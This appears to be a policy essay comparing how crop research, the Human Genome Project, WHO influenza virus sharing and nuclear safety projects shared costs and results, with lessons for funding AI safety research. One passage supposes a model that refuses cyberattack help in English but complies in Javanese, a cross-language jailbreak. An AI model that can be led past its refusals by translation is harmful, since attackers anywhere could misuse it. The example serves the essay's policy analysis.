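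The principles allow some exclusivity. A seed company may be unwilling to pay to multiply and advertise a new hybrid if a competitor can sell the same hybrid a year later. A centre can therefore give one company the sole right to sell it, provided that the right is as limited as possible in time, territory and use. Public researchers must still be able to work with the hybrid, and the centre must be able to supply it to others in a food emergency. This is a practical answer to the conflict Arrow described between rewarding investment and spreading its results, and the centre has to judge how much exclusivity a company needs.

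Seed samples are covered by separate rules in the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, adopted in 2001 and usually called the Plant Treaty. Member countries pool samples of 64 listed food and forage crops, and CGIAR's centres put their collections under the same rules in 2006. Anyone who wants a sample for breeding, research or training signs a standard contract and gets it free or for a small handling charge. The recipient may not claim intellectual property that would keep others from using the sample in the form received.

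The contract was also supposed to raise money for farmers in developing countries, who had bred and preserved much of this diversity. If a company uses a sample to make a new variety and then prevents others from breeding with it, the company owes a common fund 0.77% of its sales of that variety, or $77,000 a year on annual seed sales of $10 million.

Very few companies have paid. Nunhems, a vegetable-seed company, paid about $119,000 for ten varieties in 2018. Most of the fund's money has come from governments. Down To Earth's *At a crossroads of sovereignty and science* (2025) rightly blames rich countries and seed companies for being non-committal about payment, but the contract also makes payment easy to avoid. Payment is compulsory only for a variety that other breeders cannot use, typically because of a patent. Many companies, especially in Europe, rely on plant breeders' rights, which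 let competitors breed from a protected variety, so they are only encouraged to pay. A new variety can also take ten years or more to reach the market, and a breeder can often find similar material in the company's collection or in a country outside the treaty.

Companies may also avoid payment by using published gene sequences. A breeder can study a sequence in a public database, identify a gene for disease resistance and look for that gene in plants the company already has. Since the contract covers seed, a company that never orders the seed may owe nothing. Charging for access is even harder when the valuable part is information that anyone can download.

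Governments spent twelve years negotiating a fix. Under one proposal, a company would subscribe to the whole pool by paying a small percentage of its seed sales, so nobody would have to trace a particular sample through ten years of crosses. Negotiators also wanted to extend the pool from the listed crops to all plant genetic resources for food and agriculture.

The treaty's governing body met in Lima in November 2025 and failed to agree on the reform, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *11th Session of the ITPGRFA Governing Body* (2025). Developing countries from Latin America, Africa, the Near East and Asia rejected a last-minute compromise by the Swiss chair. Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel (2025), writing for the advocacy group Third World Network in *Seed Treaty*, say the compromise clearly favoured developed countries. Amendments need consensus, so the rejection blocked them.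 The meeting adopted decisions on farmers' rights and conservation but put off the reform until its next session, according to Down To Earth's *The Lima standoff and the rise of "biodiversity cartels"*. The old contract therefore stays in force, gaps included. Indonesia had made a similar complaint about influenza viruses, after samples it sent to the World Health Organization's surveillance network reached companies whose vaccines it could not afford.

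The refusal makes sense for a country that supplies many plants and has few breeders. Extending the pool would require it to give up bargaining power over more species immediately, in exchange for payments that had barely materialised under the existing system. But plant diseases can spread before the next session, and a country that withholds its seed may also lose access to a variety it will need.

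### Where AI safety differs from crops

Wheat bred for Mexico may fail in Sudan, and finding that out takes several seasons. A developer in any country can download a safety test and run it the same afternoon. The test may need changes for another language or another kind of model, but these depend much more on the developer's systems than on its location. The need for local adaptation kept many foreign farmers from using American and CGIAR research for years, and it also kept some of the benefit at home. A country that pays for safety research should therefore expect a smaller head start than the farm figures imply. The people abroad who are best placed to use safety research also work for a few rich companies, whereas the CGIAR centres were trying to reach hundreds of millions of poor farmers.

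Donors also rarely saw the recipients of their seed as strategic rivals. In the 1960s many American officials thought that better harvests would make poor countries less likely to turn communist, so Cold War strategy was a reason to give the research away. Congress still restricted agricultural aid through the Bumpers Amendment, when the only threat was competition from foreign soybean farmers. The recipients most able to use an AI safety method include a country's main military rival. A method that also improves a model's abilities could help that rival in ways that a better variety of rice would not.

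Finally, the results of agricultural research are easier to measure, because a farmer can weigh a harvest. Safety research mainly prevents accidents, and no government has fifty years of records from which to estimate how many it prevented. Safety researchers who ask for public money will have nothing comparable to the 10:1 figure for CGIAR, and even that figure was not enough to protect CGIAR's funding in 2025.

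## Daily release of data in the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and worked out the order of the roughly three billion chemical units, called bases, in human DNA. Two funders paid for most of the human sequencing and could impose one rule on almost everyone doing it, whereas CGIAR's donors each decide how much to give and for what. From 1996, the project's laboratories agreed to post new stretches of sequence online within about a day of producing them. Anyone could use the data for free, including a company competing to finish first.

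### Who paid and who sequenced

The project cost $3 billion over 13 years, according to yourgenome's *Who was involved in the Human Genome Project?*. That money also paid for gene maps, new technology and sequencing the DNA of five other species, so the human sequence alone cost less. Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018) report in *The Bermuda Triangle* that NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, together funded 90% of the human sequencing. The American Department of Energy and the governments of the other four countries paid for most of the rest.

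| Country | Main funders of human sequencing | Part in the work |
|---|---|---|
| United States | NIH, Department of Energy | Four of the five centres that did most of the work from 1999 |
| Britain | Wellcome Trust | The fifth, the Sanger Centre near Cambridge |
| Japan | Science and Technology Agency | Much of chromosomes 21 and 22, and parts of others |
| France | National research agency | Parts of chromosomes 3 and 14; in 1998 it planned to do 5–10% of the genome |
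| Germany | Federal research ministry | Three groups, in Jena, Berlin and Braunschweig |
| China | Academy of Sciences, science ministry | Joined in 1999 and did about 1% |

Centres often worked on the same chromosome. A table from the period, *Chromosome-Based View of Sequencing Activity*, lists the Jena group as working on five chromosomes, four of which it shared with at least one other centre. Without early notice of each other's results, two centres could easily have paid to sequence the same stretch.

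### What the centres had to release

About 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda in February 1996, when 99% of the human genome was still unsequenced. John Sulston of the Sanger Centre and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis proposed that everyone release data daily. They already did this with their data on the DNA of a small worm, which helped scattered laboratories coordinate and catch mistakes.

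Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, and software joins the overlapping ones into longer pieces. Under what became known as the Bermuda Principles, a centre would post any piece longer than 1,000 bases on its website automatically, preferably every day, errors included. It would submit finished, annotated sequences to the public databases immediately. A year later the participants raised the threshold to 2,000 bases and defined "finished" as no more than one error in 10,000.

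According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence*, centres were to release unfinished pieces "as soon as possible", and only some would do so daily. In 1997 a few still released data only every three months. Even this schedule was faster than the previous American rule, which allowed six months, and much faster than the usual practice of waiting for a journal article.

Besides coordination, the funders wanted to discourage patents on raw DNA. Several companies were trying to patent fragments of genes whose function nobody knew, and NIH had also tried before giving up in 1994. Once a sequence is public, it is much harder to claim as a new invention. The funders also thought a few large, publicly funded centres should not have first choice of the genes.

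Some good scientists strongly opposed the daily release rule. Maynard Olson, who had mapped the yeast genome, boycotted the meeting. He said a laboratory needed more than 24 hours just to find out whether its machine was working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who ran a sequencing institute in Maryland, objected to imposing on every laboratory a practice that suited the largest ones. Sulston replied that the daily data were only a preview, which people could ignore, and that the finished sequence would be as accurate as before.

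### Removing the reward for holding back

Suppose two laboratories are searching for disease genes. Each gains 10 from reading the other's data and 4 from keeping its own private for six months, because it can search that data first. If both release their data, each gets 10. If only one does, the laboratory that holds back gets 14 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so both hold back and get 4. A grant worth more than 4, available only to laboratories that release their data, would make releasing the better choice for each and leave both better off.

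In the races to find the genes for cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease, human genetics laboratories often kept data from competitors, sometimes even after publication. Francis Collins, who led NIH's genome programme, had competed in these races, and he was taken aback when Sulston first demanded immediate release as a condition of working together.

The Wellcome Trust made the Bermuda Principles a condition of its human sequencing grants in 1996. NIH attached a similar condition to its pilot grants that April, though it required release only "as rapidly as possible". The Bayh–Dole Act gave grantees the right to seek patents, so NIH could not forbid them. It warned instead that it would watch for attempts to patent large blocks of raw sequence. Its grantees seem to have made no such attempts, though they did patent many genes whose function they had worked out.

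Each centre also announced which regions it meant to sequence, and from 1997 it could claim only about three times as much as it had released in the previous year. A centre that released 10 million bases, for example, could claim about 30 million. A centre that withheld its data would have had to leave more of the genome to the others.

### Bringing other governments into line

NIH and the Wellcome Trust could not withdraw grants paid by other governments. Germany's research ministry let its laboratories keep data confidential for up to six months and then gave eight drug and chemical companies access three months before the public. In March 1997, Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy wrote to the ministry that Germany would not really be part of the project if this continued. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencers, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly DM20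 million unless he could publish immediately. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted the sequencing groups. The ministry may not have given up much, since it later found no patent that it could trace directly to the companies' early access.

Japan's agency held finished sequences for about three months before releasing them. A similar letter followed in 1998, and the agency then let its leading sequencer follow the Bermuda Principles without changing its written policy. France's national centre released its own human data daily but would not promise the same for projects it shared with other French laboratories. China accepted daily release as a condition of joining.

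Anyone excluded from the project could still have used the data, which were on the internet. But German scientists would have lost their standing in the most prestigious project in biology and their say in who sequenced what. The project worked like the clubs discussed earlier that publish their findings and reserve other benefits for members.

However, daily release put more German and French patents at risk than American ones, because an American inventor had a year after publication to apply for a patent, while in much of the world publication ruled one out immediately. American politicians still worried about giving too much away. One Department of Energy official recalled that some of their support depended at first on getting foreign governments to comply, which echoes the earlier complaint about Japan.

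### The race with Celera

In May 1998, Venter announced that a new company, later named Celera Genomics, would sequence the human genome within three years and for much less money. It would skip the slow mapping step, break the DNA up at random and use computers to put the pieces in order. Celera planned to sell subscriptions to its database and patent a limited number of promising genes.

Celera could download everything the public laboratories released, and it used their data. The public laboratories could not use Celera's data in the same way, because its terms barred users from redistributing its sequence. Celera paid for a great deal of sequencing itself, so it was not simply a free-rider, but its subscribers could use both sets of data while everyone else had only the public data.

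The public project nearly lost its funding because of the announcement. Some critics wanted Congress to stop paying for work that a company would do anyway, and a House committee held a hearing that June. Collins told the committee that Celera's promise to release data every three months was not binding and that the company's shareholders might change their minds. Daily release, which many of the project's own scientists had resisted, became one of the main reasons to keep the project going. The laboratories could not have made that argument if they had closed their databases to keep Celera out.

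In response to Celera, the Wellcome Trust increased its support, the project concentrated its work in five centres, and its leaders moved the target for a finished sequence from 2005 to 2003, with a rough draft by 2001. Celera's spending did not lead the funders to spend less, evidently because a sequence behind a paywall was a poor substitute for a free one.

By keeping its data open, the public project helped a competitor, exposed its unfinished work and gave up some chances to patent. In return, it kept its political support, and biologists could use the data years before the genome was complete. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, a Harvard biologist checked the new sequences every night for genes active in nerve cells.

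### What Celera's restrictions did to later research

The public project and Celera both published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there, but the public project continued and by 2003 had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Some genes were therefore available only from Celera for up to two years. Academics could view them for free and publish research on them. Drug companies knew the genes would soon be free, but paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access because they did not want to wait. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence.

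The economist Heidi Williams used these genes to study how restrictions affect later research. *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012), published in a journal in 2013, compared 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced with 2,851 that the public project first sequenced in 2001.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Public genes |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene on its links to traits or diseases, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
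| Share with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Share used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These gaps exaggerate the effect, because public laboratories had targeted some genes that already looked medically important, leaving Celera with less promising ones on average. Biologists had also written fewer papers about Celera's genes before 2001. When Williams adjusted for those earlier papers, the gap in later papers shrank from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, about 15% of the average for all genes. The gap in diagnostic tests fell to 1.4 percentage points, about 23% of the average. She summarises the reduction in research and products as 20% to 30%, which fits most of her measures but is a little high for papers in this comparison.

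Her other two tests deal with selection better. One follows the same genes over time, so a gene's inherent promise cannot explain the result. In that test, Celera's restrictions were associated with 0.11 fewer papers per gene each year, compared with an average of 0.24. The other test uses only Celera's genes and compares the 1,047 that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier papers on a gene did not predict which year it became public. Publications rose for each group in the year it became public, and the later group soon caught up in papers per year. But genes in the later group remained less likely to have a known link to a trait or disease, by about as much as one lost year of research would explain.

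Williams suggests that the companies may not have negotiated licences because a firm with an idea for a test would have had to reveal it to Celera, which was developing its own products. This is Arrow's problem of selling information, except that the buyer is the one with a secret to protect. Even academics were unsure of Celera's terms, and one wondered whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

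The study does not show whether research fell overall, because some scientists may have switched from Celera's genes to others. It also leaves out the benefit of Celera's entry. If competition led to the whole genome being sequenced a year or two earlier, that could easily outweigh the delay to 6% of the genes. The study takes Celera's work as given and evaluates whether it would have been better to pay the company a lump sum and release the data.

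Gene patents seem to have done less harm than Celera's contracts. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), the economists Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams compared genes in successful patent applications with similar genes in unsuccessful ones. They found that patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or products. One possible reason is that a patent discloses the sequence, while Celera's contracts limited who could obtain the data and pass them on. The findings on Celera and on patents make a stronger case for publishing research than for abolishing every right over its use.

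### The limits of one rule for everyone

Daily release was easier for laboratories to accept because it applied to all of them at once. Each laboratory gave up the head start it had on its own data and got everyone else's data in return. An exception for one country would have weakened that bargain, and participants at the 1997 meeting feared that the German policy would endanger early release elsewhere.

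But the funders could bind only those who needed their money or wanted to belong to the project, and Celera had money from investors. Frontier AI developers can also pay for their own safety research, so a condition on government grants would leave out much of the field. Enforcement was also unusually easy in genomics, because everyone knew which stretch of DNA a centre had claimed and anyone could count the bases it had released. A government that funds safety research does not know beforehand what a team will find, so it may never notice that the team has withheld something.

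The project provides no evidence of how daily release would work for dangerous information. Participants at the Bermuda meetings argued about errors, credit and patents. The human sequence had no obvious military use, so no government had to decide whether each day's data would help an enemy.

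## Influenza virus sharing and Indonesia's refusal

Every laboratory in the Human Genome Project could use the data that the others released. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates an influenza network whose members also share freely, but many of them cannot make vaccines. These countries send in virus samples from their patients, and companies elsewhere use the samples to make vaccines that the countries may be unable to buy. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infected people but killed most of those it did infect.

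### From a patient to a vaccine

Flu viruses keep changing, so vaccine makers need recent samples. CIDRAP News' *System for global pandemic vaccine development challenged* (2007) describes how national laboratories isolated viruses from patients and sent them through regional laboratories to WHO's collaborating centres, then in Tokyo, Melbourne, London and Atlanta. The centres read the viruses' genes to see which strains were emerging. According to Infection Control Today, the network also develops candidate vaccine viruses, which manufacturers use as the starting point for a vaccine.

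For about 50 years the network relied on goodwill, with WHO's members covering its costs and nobody paying for the viruses. Virus samples are nearly non-rival because a laboratory can grow more from each one, but vaccine doses are rival, and in a pandemic there would have been far too few. *Donor Leverage and Access to Bird Flu Vaccines* quotes a *Lancet* editorial that put the need at 6.2 billion doses and the world's manufacturing capacity at 500 million. Most of the manufacturers were in rich countries, which were also their main customers.

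### Why Indonesia stopped

Indonesia's health minister and three colleagues published the government's account in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008). According to CIDRAP News' summary of it, *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008), the government sent all its specimens to laboratories in the United States and Hong Kong from its first human cases in July 2005 until the end of 2006.

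Indonesia's first complaints were about scientific credit. From April 2006, foreign scientists presented analyses of Indonesian viruses at meetings without asking or telling Indonesia. Others offered Indonesian experts co-authorship only when a paper was nearly finished. China withheld samples for a time that year over a similar complaint.

In May 2006, eight members of one family caught or probably caught H5N1, and seven died. Some people feared that a pandemic had begun, and critics attacked Indonesia for letting only a small group of researchers see the viruses' genetic sequences. The government then decided to put its sequences in GenBank, a public database, but it stopped sharing its virus samples only months later.

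Late in 2006, a journalist confirmed to Indonesian officials that an Australian company was planning a vaccine based on a virus Indonesia had given to WHO. According to Indonesia, WHO had promised in March 2005 that its laboratories would not pass samples outside the network without the supplying country's permission. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) reports that WHO also acknowledged patent applications on modified versions of shared viruses, again without the suppliers' consent. In January 2007, the Indonesian government decided to withhold its specimens.

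Project Syndicate's *When “Sovereignty” Risks Global Health*, a hostile commentary, claims that Indonesia had shared samples from only two of its more than 135 known patients since 2005. This is hard to reconcile with the government's claim that it sent all its samples until the end of 2006, but neither account suggests that many left the country after that.

Indonesia's refusal was never quite complete. In February 2007 it agreed in a joint statement with WHO to resume sharing, according to the American Society of International Law. It sent some samples that May, which an official described as "a donation, a courtesy" in WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples*, and reportedly sent others from two fatal cases in Bali a few months later. It also negotiated an agreement with the vaccine maker Baxter, which said the deal would not stop Indonesia from sharing its viruses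 with others. Indonesia seems to have cared more about getting access to vaccines than about keeping its viruses secret.

### Who owns a virus

Indonesia argued that the system was unfair because poor countries supplied viruses without payment, and companies in rich countries got them for free and then patented products that the suppliers could not afford. Suwit Wibulpolprasert of Thailand told WHO's executive board that when a pandemic came, "they survive and we die".

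Indonesia also claimed to own the samples. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognises each state's control over the biological resources in its territory. Outsiders must get the state's consent and agree terms with it before using genetic material. Fidler replies that the treaty was meant to protect plants, animals and other resources that people had looked after, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and the aim was to eradicate it. He seems to be right about the treaty's purpose, but his argument does not answer the complaint about vaccines.

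The American delegation to WHO argued that the revised International Health Regulations, WHO's binding rules on disease outbreaks, required countries to share samples without preconditions. Indonesia pointed out that the regulations require countries to share "public health information" and never expressly mention sharing samples. Fidler sets out a respectable case for each reading and thinks neither side wanted a definitive ruling.

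The practical objection to Indonesia's refusal was stronger than the legal one. Without its viruses, scientists might miss a change that let H5N1 spread easily between people, and diagnostic tests and vaccines might not match the circulating strain. Indonesia had already had more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country, so it was likely to be among the first to suffer. But a well-matched vaccine does little for a country that will not receive any, so by withholding samples Indonesia mainly gave up early warning and better tests.

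Suppose a country's virus samples are worth 100 a year to the countries that make vaccines and 10 a year to the country itself. If it withholds them for four years, it loses 40. If it then wins vaccine commitments worth 15 a year, it recovers that loss in less than three years. The vaccine-making countries would gladly give up 15 a year to regain 100. But the gamble goes badly wrong if a pandemic begins before the two sides settle.

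In Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, small allies' contributions hardly matter, but Indonesia's mattered because no other country could supply the strains circulating there. Fidler concluded that the dispute had shown that withholding samples was a useful way to make richer countries bargain.

### The 2011 framework

In May 2007 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states make its main decisions, asked WHO to work out a fairer system. After four years of negotiations, the assembly endorsed the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. The 2009 flu pandemic had begun and ended during those negotiations, so Indonesia's refusal may not have been the only reason for the agreement. The framework is not a binding treaty, but it uses binding contracts.

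A country that finds a flu virus with pandemic potential sends it to a laboratory in WHO's network. A contract called Standard Material Transfer Agreement 1 sets the terms for sharing the virus among the network's laboratories.

A company outside the network that wants the virus must sign a different contract with WHO, Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2. According to *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*, a vaccine maker typically has to either donate at least 10% of the pandemic vaccine it produces or reserve that share for WHO at affordable prices. The percentage applies to production in real time, so a company making 20 million doses a month would owe WHO 2 million that month, not after richer customers had received their full orders. Other commitments cover antiviral drugs and diagnostic tests. *A roadmap to equity in pandemic preparedness, prevention and response* also mentions royalty-free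 licences for making vaccine in developing countries.

Companies that use the network also pay for it between pandemics. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* puts the total at $28 million a year from makers of vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. WHO uses the money to help countries prepare for pandemic flu, to respond when a pandemic comes, and to pay its staff who run the framework. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* explains that payments depend on a company's sales of seasonal flu vaccine, and that most manufacturers pay even though they do not have to. Some are frustrated because they feel WHO gives too little attention to their views on how to spend the money.

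### What the framework has raised

In 15 years, WHO has collected $350 million, signed more than 100 contracts with outside users and supported 86 countries, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. The contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production.

Other attempts to charge for biological material have raised far less. Seed companies have paid almost nothing under the Plant Treaty. Governments launched the Cali Fund in 2025 to collect money from companies that profit from genetic sequences, and expected it to raise about $1 billion a year. By 10 November 2026 it had received $10,588, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026).

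Flu companies probably pay because they regularly need new viruses from the network. WHO can base its request on their sales, without tracing what each company did with a sample. The Cali Fund also avoids tracing individual sequences, but it has more than 20,000 potential payers, who can already download the sequences for free and would lose nothing by not paying.

The vaccine commitments are still untested, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011. The framework covers only influenza, so it did not apply to COVID-19. Even if every company keeps its promise, 11% of production would meet only a small part of the need. On the *Lancet*'s 2007 figures, it would have been 55 million doses, less than 1% of what the world needed. Factories can make more now, but even if they could supply everyone, 11% would not cover Africa, which has well over 11% of the world's people. The contracts also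 do not bind the governments of the countries where the factories are, and those governments may want to keep the doses. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* reports doubts about whether WHO has as much bargaining power as the framework's supporters expected.

The contracts also have a gap much like the Plant Treaty's. *Navigating the policy landscape* notes that the framework's definition of biological materials leaves out genetic sequence data, so a company that can make a vaccine from a published sequence may never have to sign one.

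Countries also shared viruses before any contract existed. Within days of receiving the new pandemic virus in 2009, WHO's collaborating centres passed it to the laboratories that prepare vaccine strains, according to *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines*. The framework may therefore do more to keep countries willing to share than to speed up sharing.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries quickly shared samples and sequences of the virus, but many waited a long time for vaccines. Health Policy Watch's *An equitable pandemic agreement is a global public good* therefore argues that manufacturers should have a duty that matches each country's duty to share. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, extends the influenza bargain to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. But governments left the details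 to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and they cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex.

Negotiators of an annex to the WHO pandemic agreement missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and extended it by a year. Their ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026 without an agreed annex, though participants said they had made significant progress. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that they will meet again in January, February and March and still aim to finish by May 2027.

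*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing proposals. The African Group wants countries to keep control of their samples and raw data and give access through national and regional institutions. Under its plan, a manufacturer would need one agreement with the country or regional hub for the data and another with WHO on sharing the benefits (UA.News, *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*). The European Union would rather connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules. Both proposals include binding contracts and an identifier that would stay attached to each sample and any sequence derived from it.

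*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) is a Third World Network report on the disputed text. The network sides with developing countries. The main disagreements follow, although neither group of states is unanimous.

| Issue | Many developing states | Many richer states |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Standard contracts that tie access to benefits from the start | No blanket duties on researchers at the earliest stages |
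| Access to sequences | Identified users who have accepted terms | Anonymous access |
| Reporting a new pathogen | After the country has assessed the risk | Within 24 hours of identifying it |
| When benefits are due | In smaller outbreaks as well as pandemics | Some want the pathogens early but will not promise products that early |
| Definition of the pathogens covered | "Comprised of" fixed categories | "Including" those categories |

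Using "comprised of" rather than "including" would make the definition closed, so each side would know which pathogens it had to share and which products it could claim in return.

Anonymous access would make it very hard to show that a company had used a particular country's sequence. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* says that anonymous access would make benefit-sharing impossible to operate. Richer states worry that a rigid system would slow research and drive users to other sources. Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict because the checks that would make companies pay would also make the data harder to use.

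Indonesia, speaking for a group of 33 mostly developing and emerging countries, told the November meeting that they did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic. A delegate from another developing country told Ramakrishnan that countries like theirs would not accept a duty to share pathogens unless richer states agreed to share benefits early.

James Love of the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International doubts that withholding access gives these countries much power. In a pandemic the same pathogen appears in many places, and a company can usually get it from someone who asks for nothing in return. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) proposes that governments impose the duty to share when they authorise or buy a vaccine, so that they would not have to prove where the company got its virus.

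This would be much easier to enforce, and it would leave scientists free to exchange data. But the governments with the most power over manufacturers are those with the largest markets. Many of them are rich and would get vaccines anyway, so the plan relies on them to use that power to help other countries.

### What a state without frontier developers could withhold

In the earlier examples, countries that lacked the capacity to use free research gained less from it. Indonesia's refusal shows that such countries may also stop supplying something that others need. AI safety researchers need information from countries that have no frontier developer, including accident reports and the results of tests in local languages. Those countries could reasonably complain if foreign companies used the information to improve products that people there could not afford.

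Incident reports are the closest equivalent to virus samples. A health ministry might learn that a hospital's AI system recommended dangerous doses of a drug, and its report could be the first warning of a fault that affects hospitals everywhere. But the same model is usually used in many countries, so another government would probably find the fault soon. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also look for the fault in its own records. The country has more to withhold if its hospitals run a downloaded model on their own computers, because the developer cannot see what happens there.

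Local-language test data would be a weaker bargaining tool than virus samples. A developer that wanted to test a model in Javanese could hire Javanese speakers who live abroad. Withholding the data would also mostly harm Javanese speakers. If the data were worth 3 a year to foreign developers and 10 to the country's own people, refusing to share them would hurt the country more than the developers. In the virus example, the outsiders lost ten times as much as the country did.

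The country would have more leverage if a gap in one language endangered everyone. Suppose a model refuses to help with a cyberattack when asked in English but agrees when asked in Javanese. A criminal anywhere could then have the request translated. Even so, developers could look for that weakness without the government's help, and would have a strong reason to once they knew about it.

Love's proposal points to control over sales as a stronger form of leverage. A government could refuse to let a developer sell its models unless the developer paid for local safety tests and shared the results. The developer could not find those customers elsewhere, whereas it can find Javanese speakers in other places. A small country might lose access to the model, so it would do better to bargain as part of a group, but the group would need common interests. China is in Indonesia's negotiating group in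 the pandemic talks, but it has its own frontier developers and might want quite different terms for AI.

Most of these countries are unlikely to refuse publicly, as Indonesia did. They may instead never set up incident reporting, because it would need money and trained staff every year and would mostly benefit foreign companies. A government that wanted those reports could offer to investigate each incident and help repair the system that failed, which would be more immediately useful to a hospital than another free paper.

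## Nuclear safety research shared with partners and rivals

Nuclear regulators and companies have funded one another's safety research since 1958, usually on the condition that funders see the results first. Each has a reason to pay because it will need the next set of results, just as vaccine makers pay WHO partly because they will need the next flu virus. Some of the funders are from rival states. The United States also once explained to the Soviet Union how to lock its nuclear weapons.

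### Why operators and states care about accidents elsewhere

On 28 April 1986, detectors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden found radioactive dust on a worker's shoes. The dust came from Chernobyl, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and the Soviet government had not yet told other countries about the accident. Rain carried the fallout as far as Wales, where some farmers could not freely sell their sheep until 2012.

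An accident can also harm operators that no fallout reaches, because they can lose sound plants over a mistake made by a company on another continent. Italians voted against nuclear power the year after Chernobyl, and Italy soon closed its reactors. Germany shut eight reactors within months of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan.

Operators also have little to lose by sharing. A power company in Ontario does not compete for customers with one in Korea, so it can explain why a pump failed without helping a competitor. Frontier AI developers sell to many of the same customers, which gives them more reason to keep quiet.

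Secrecy contributed to the Chernobyl accident. Inserting the control rods should slow a reactor down, but in Chernobyl's design it could briefly speed the reactor up. Soviet specialists knew this from earlier trouble at similar plants, but Chernobyl's operators did not understand how dangerous it was. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention that obliges them to notify one another when radioactive material may cross a border.

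In 1989 operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members report incidents to one another and send engineers to inspect one another's plants. The association keeps the inspection reports confidential. Operators probably admit more problems as a result, but outsiders cannot check whether a plant has fixed its faults.

### Sharing the cost of a reactor

Experiments cost far more than incident reports, and countries have often paid for them in groups. The main organiser is the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), whose members are mostly rich countries. In its joint projects, interested countries split the cost of a set of experiments or a shared database, according to the agency's *Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects*. In 2011 the agency was running 17 such projects on nuclear safety, according to NEA News' *NEA joint projects* (2011).

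The oldest of these joint projects began in 1958 at a research reactor in the Norwegian town of Halden. Seven countries signed the founding agreement, and members have renewed it every three years, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2008). Researchers measured how test fuel behaved in the reactor during normal operation and simulated accidents, such as a loss of cooling water.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explained in a staff paper why it was staying in the project. Power companies wanted to leave fuel in their reactors for longer, and Halden tested heavily used fuel before regulators raised the limits. The tests showed that such fuel conducts heat less well and releases more gas. The NRC (1999) used the measurements to improve the software it uses to predict how fuel rods behave. It also valued sharing the cost with members from 21 countries. The physics of a fuel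 rod is the same everywhere, so these results needed much less local adaptation than a wheat variety does.

Norway has no nuclear power plants, but as the host country it paid about 35% of the joint programme's cost, according to IFE's *The Halden Reactor Project*. IFE, the Norwegian institute that ran the reactor, employed the staff and gained the expertise, so Norway presumably paid for these local benefits more than for safer fuel.

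The arrangement had a weakness that appeared only after six decades. Members committed for three years at a time, while IFE was responsible for an ageing reactor. In June 2018 IFE closed the reactor for good. The institute's chairman said it could not handle the financial risk of running the reactor, NewsInEnglish.no reported. Many countries regarded the reactor as a strategic asset, but members had shared the cost of the research and not enough of the risk of owning the reactor. A joint fund for AI safety could have the same problem with a computing cluster if members paid for projects but left one country to maintain the machines.

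### What members pay and what they see first

Halden's members received results in a series of work reports and at two large meetings in each three-year period. The project continued after the reactor closed because researchers were still examining fuel the reactor had already irradiated. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Halden Reactor Project*, IFE finished a database of the project's fuel and materials results at the end of 2023 and released it to project members and the agency. NEA member countries outside the project can now request the data too.

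After the closure, the agency set up FIDES II, a programme of fuel and materials tests at reactors in several countries. The programme's agreement, published in a Czech government register of contracts, lists what each party pays. Payments total €27.1 million over two three-year periods, not counting contributions in kind. American organisations pay 22% of this, French ones 19% and Japanese ones 17%. Hungary's energy research centre pays €668,600, or 2.5%, and in return can use the programme's results.

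A country's contribution does not always match its size. Finland contributes €1.26 million and Korea €1.06 million, although Korea has a much larger economy and about five times as many reactors. The American contribution of €6.0 million is also less generous than it looks, because four of the experiments, with indicative funding of about €12.2 million, take place mainly at American reactors. However, the organisations that propose an experiment add money or work of their own, so these figures do not give the full American cost.

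Under the agreement, access depends on how much an organisation has put in.

| Who wants the results | What the FIDES II agreement gives them |
|---|---|
| Parties that propose an experiment and help to fund it | Joint ownership of its results |
| Other parties | Use of the results for their own research and development |
| Outside organisations on an approved list | Access during the confidential period |
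| Other NEA member countries | Results on request once the confidential period ends |
| Countries outside the NEA | No right to the results |

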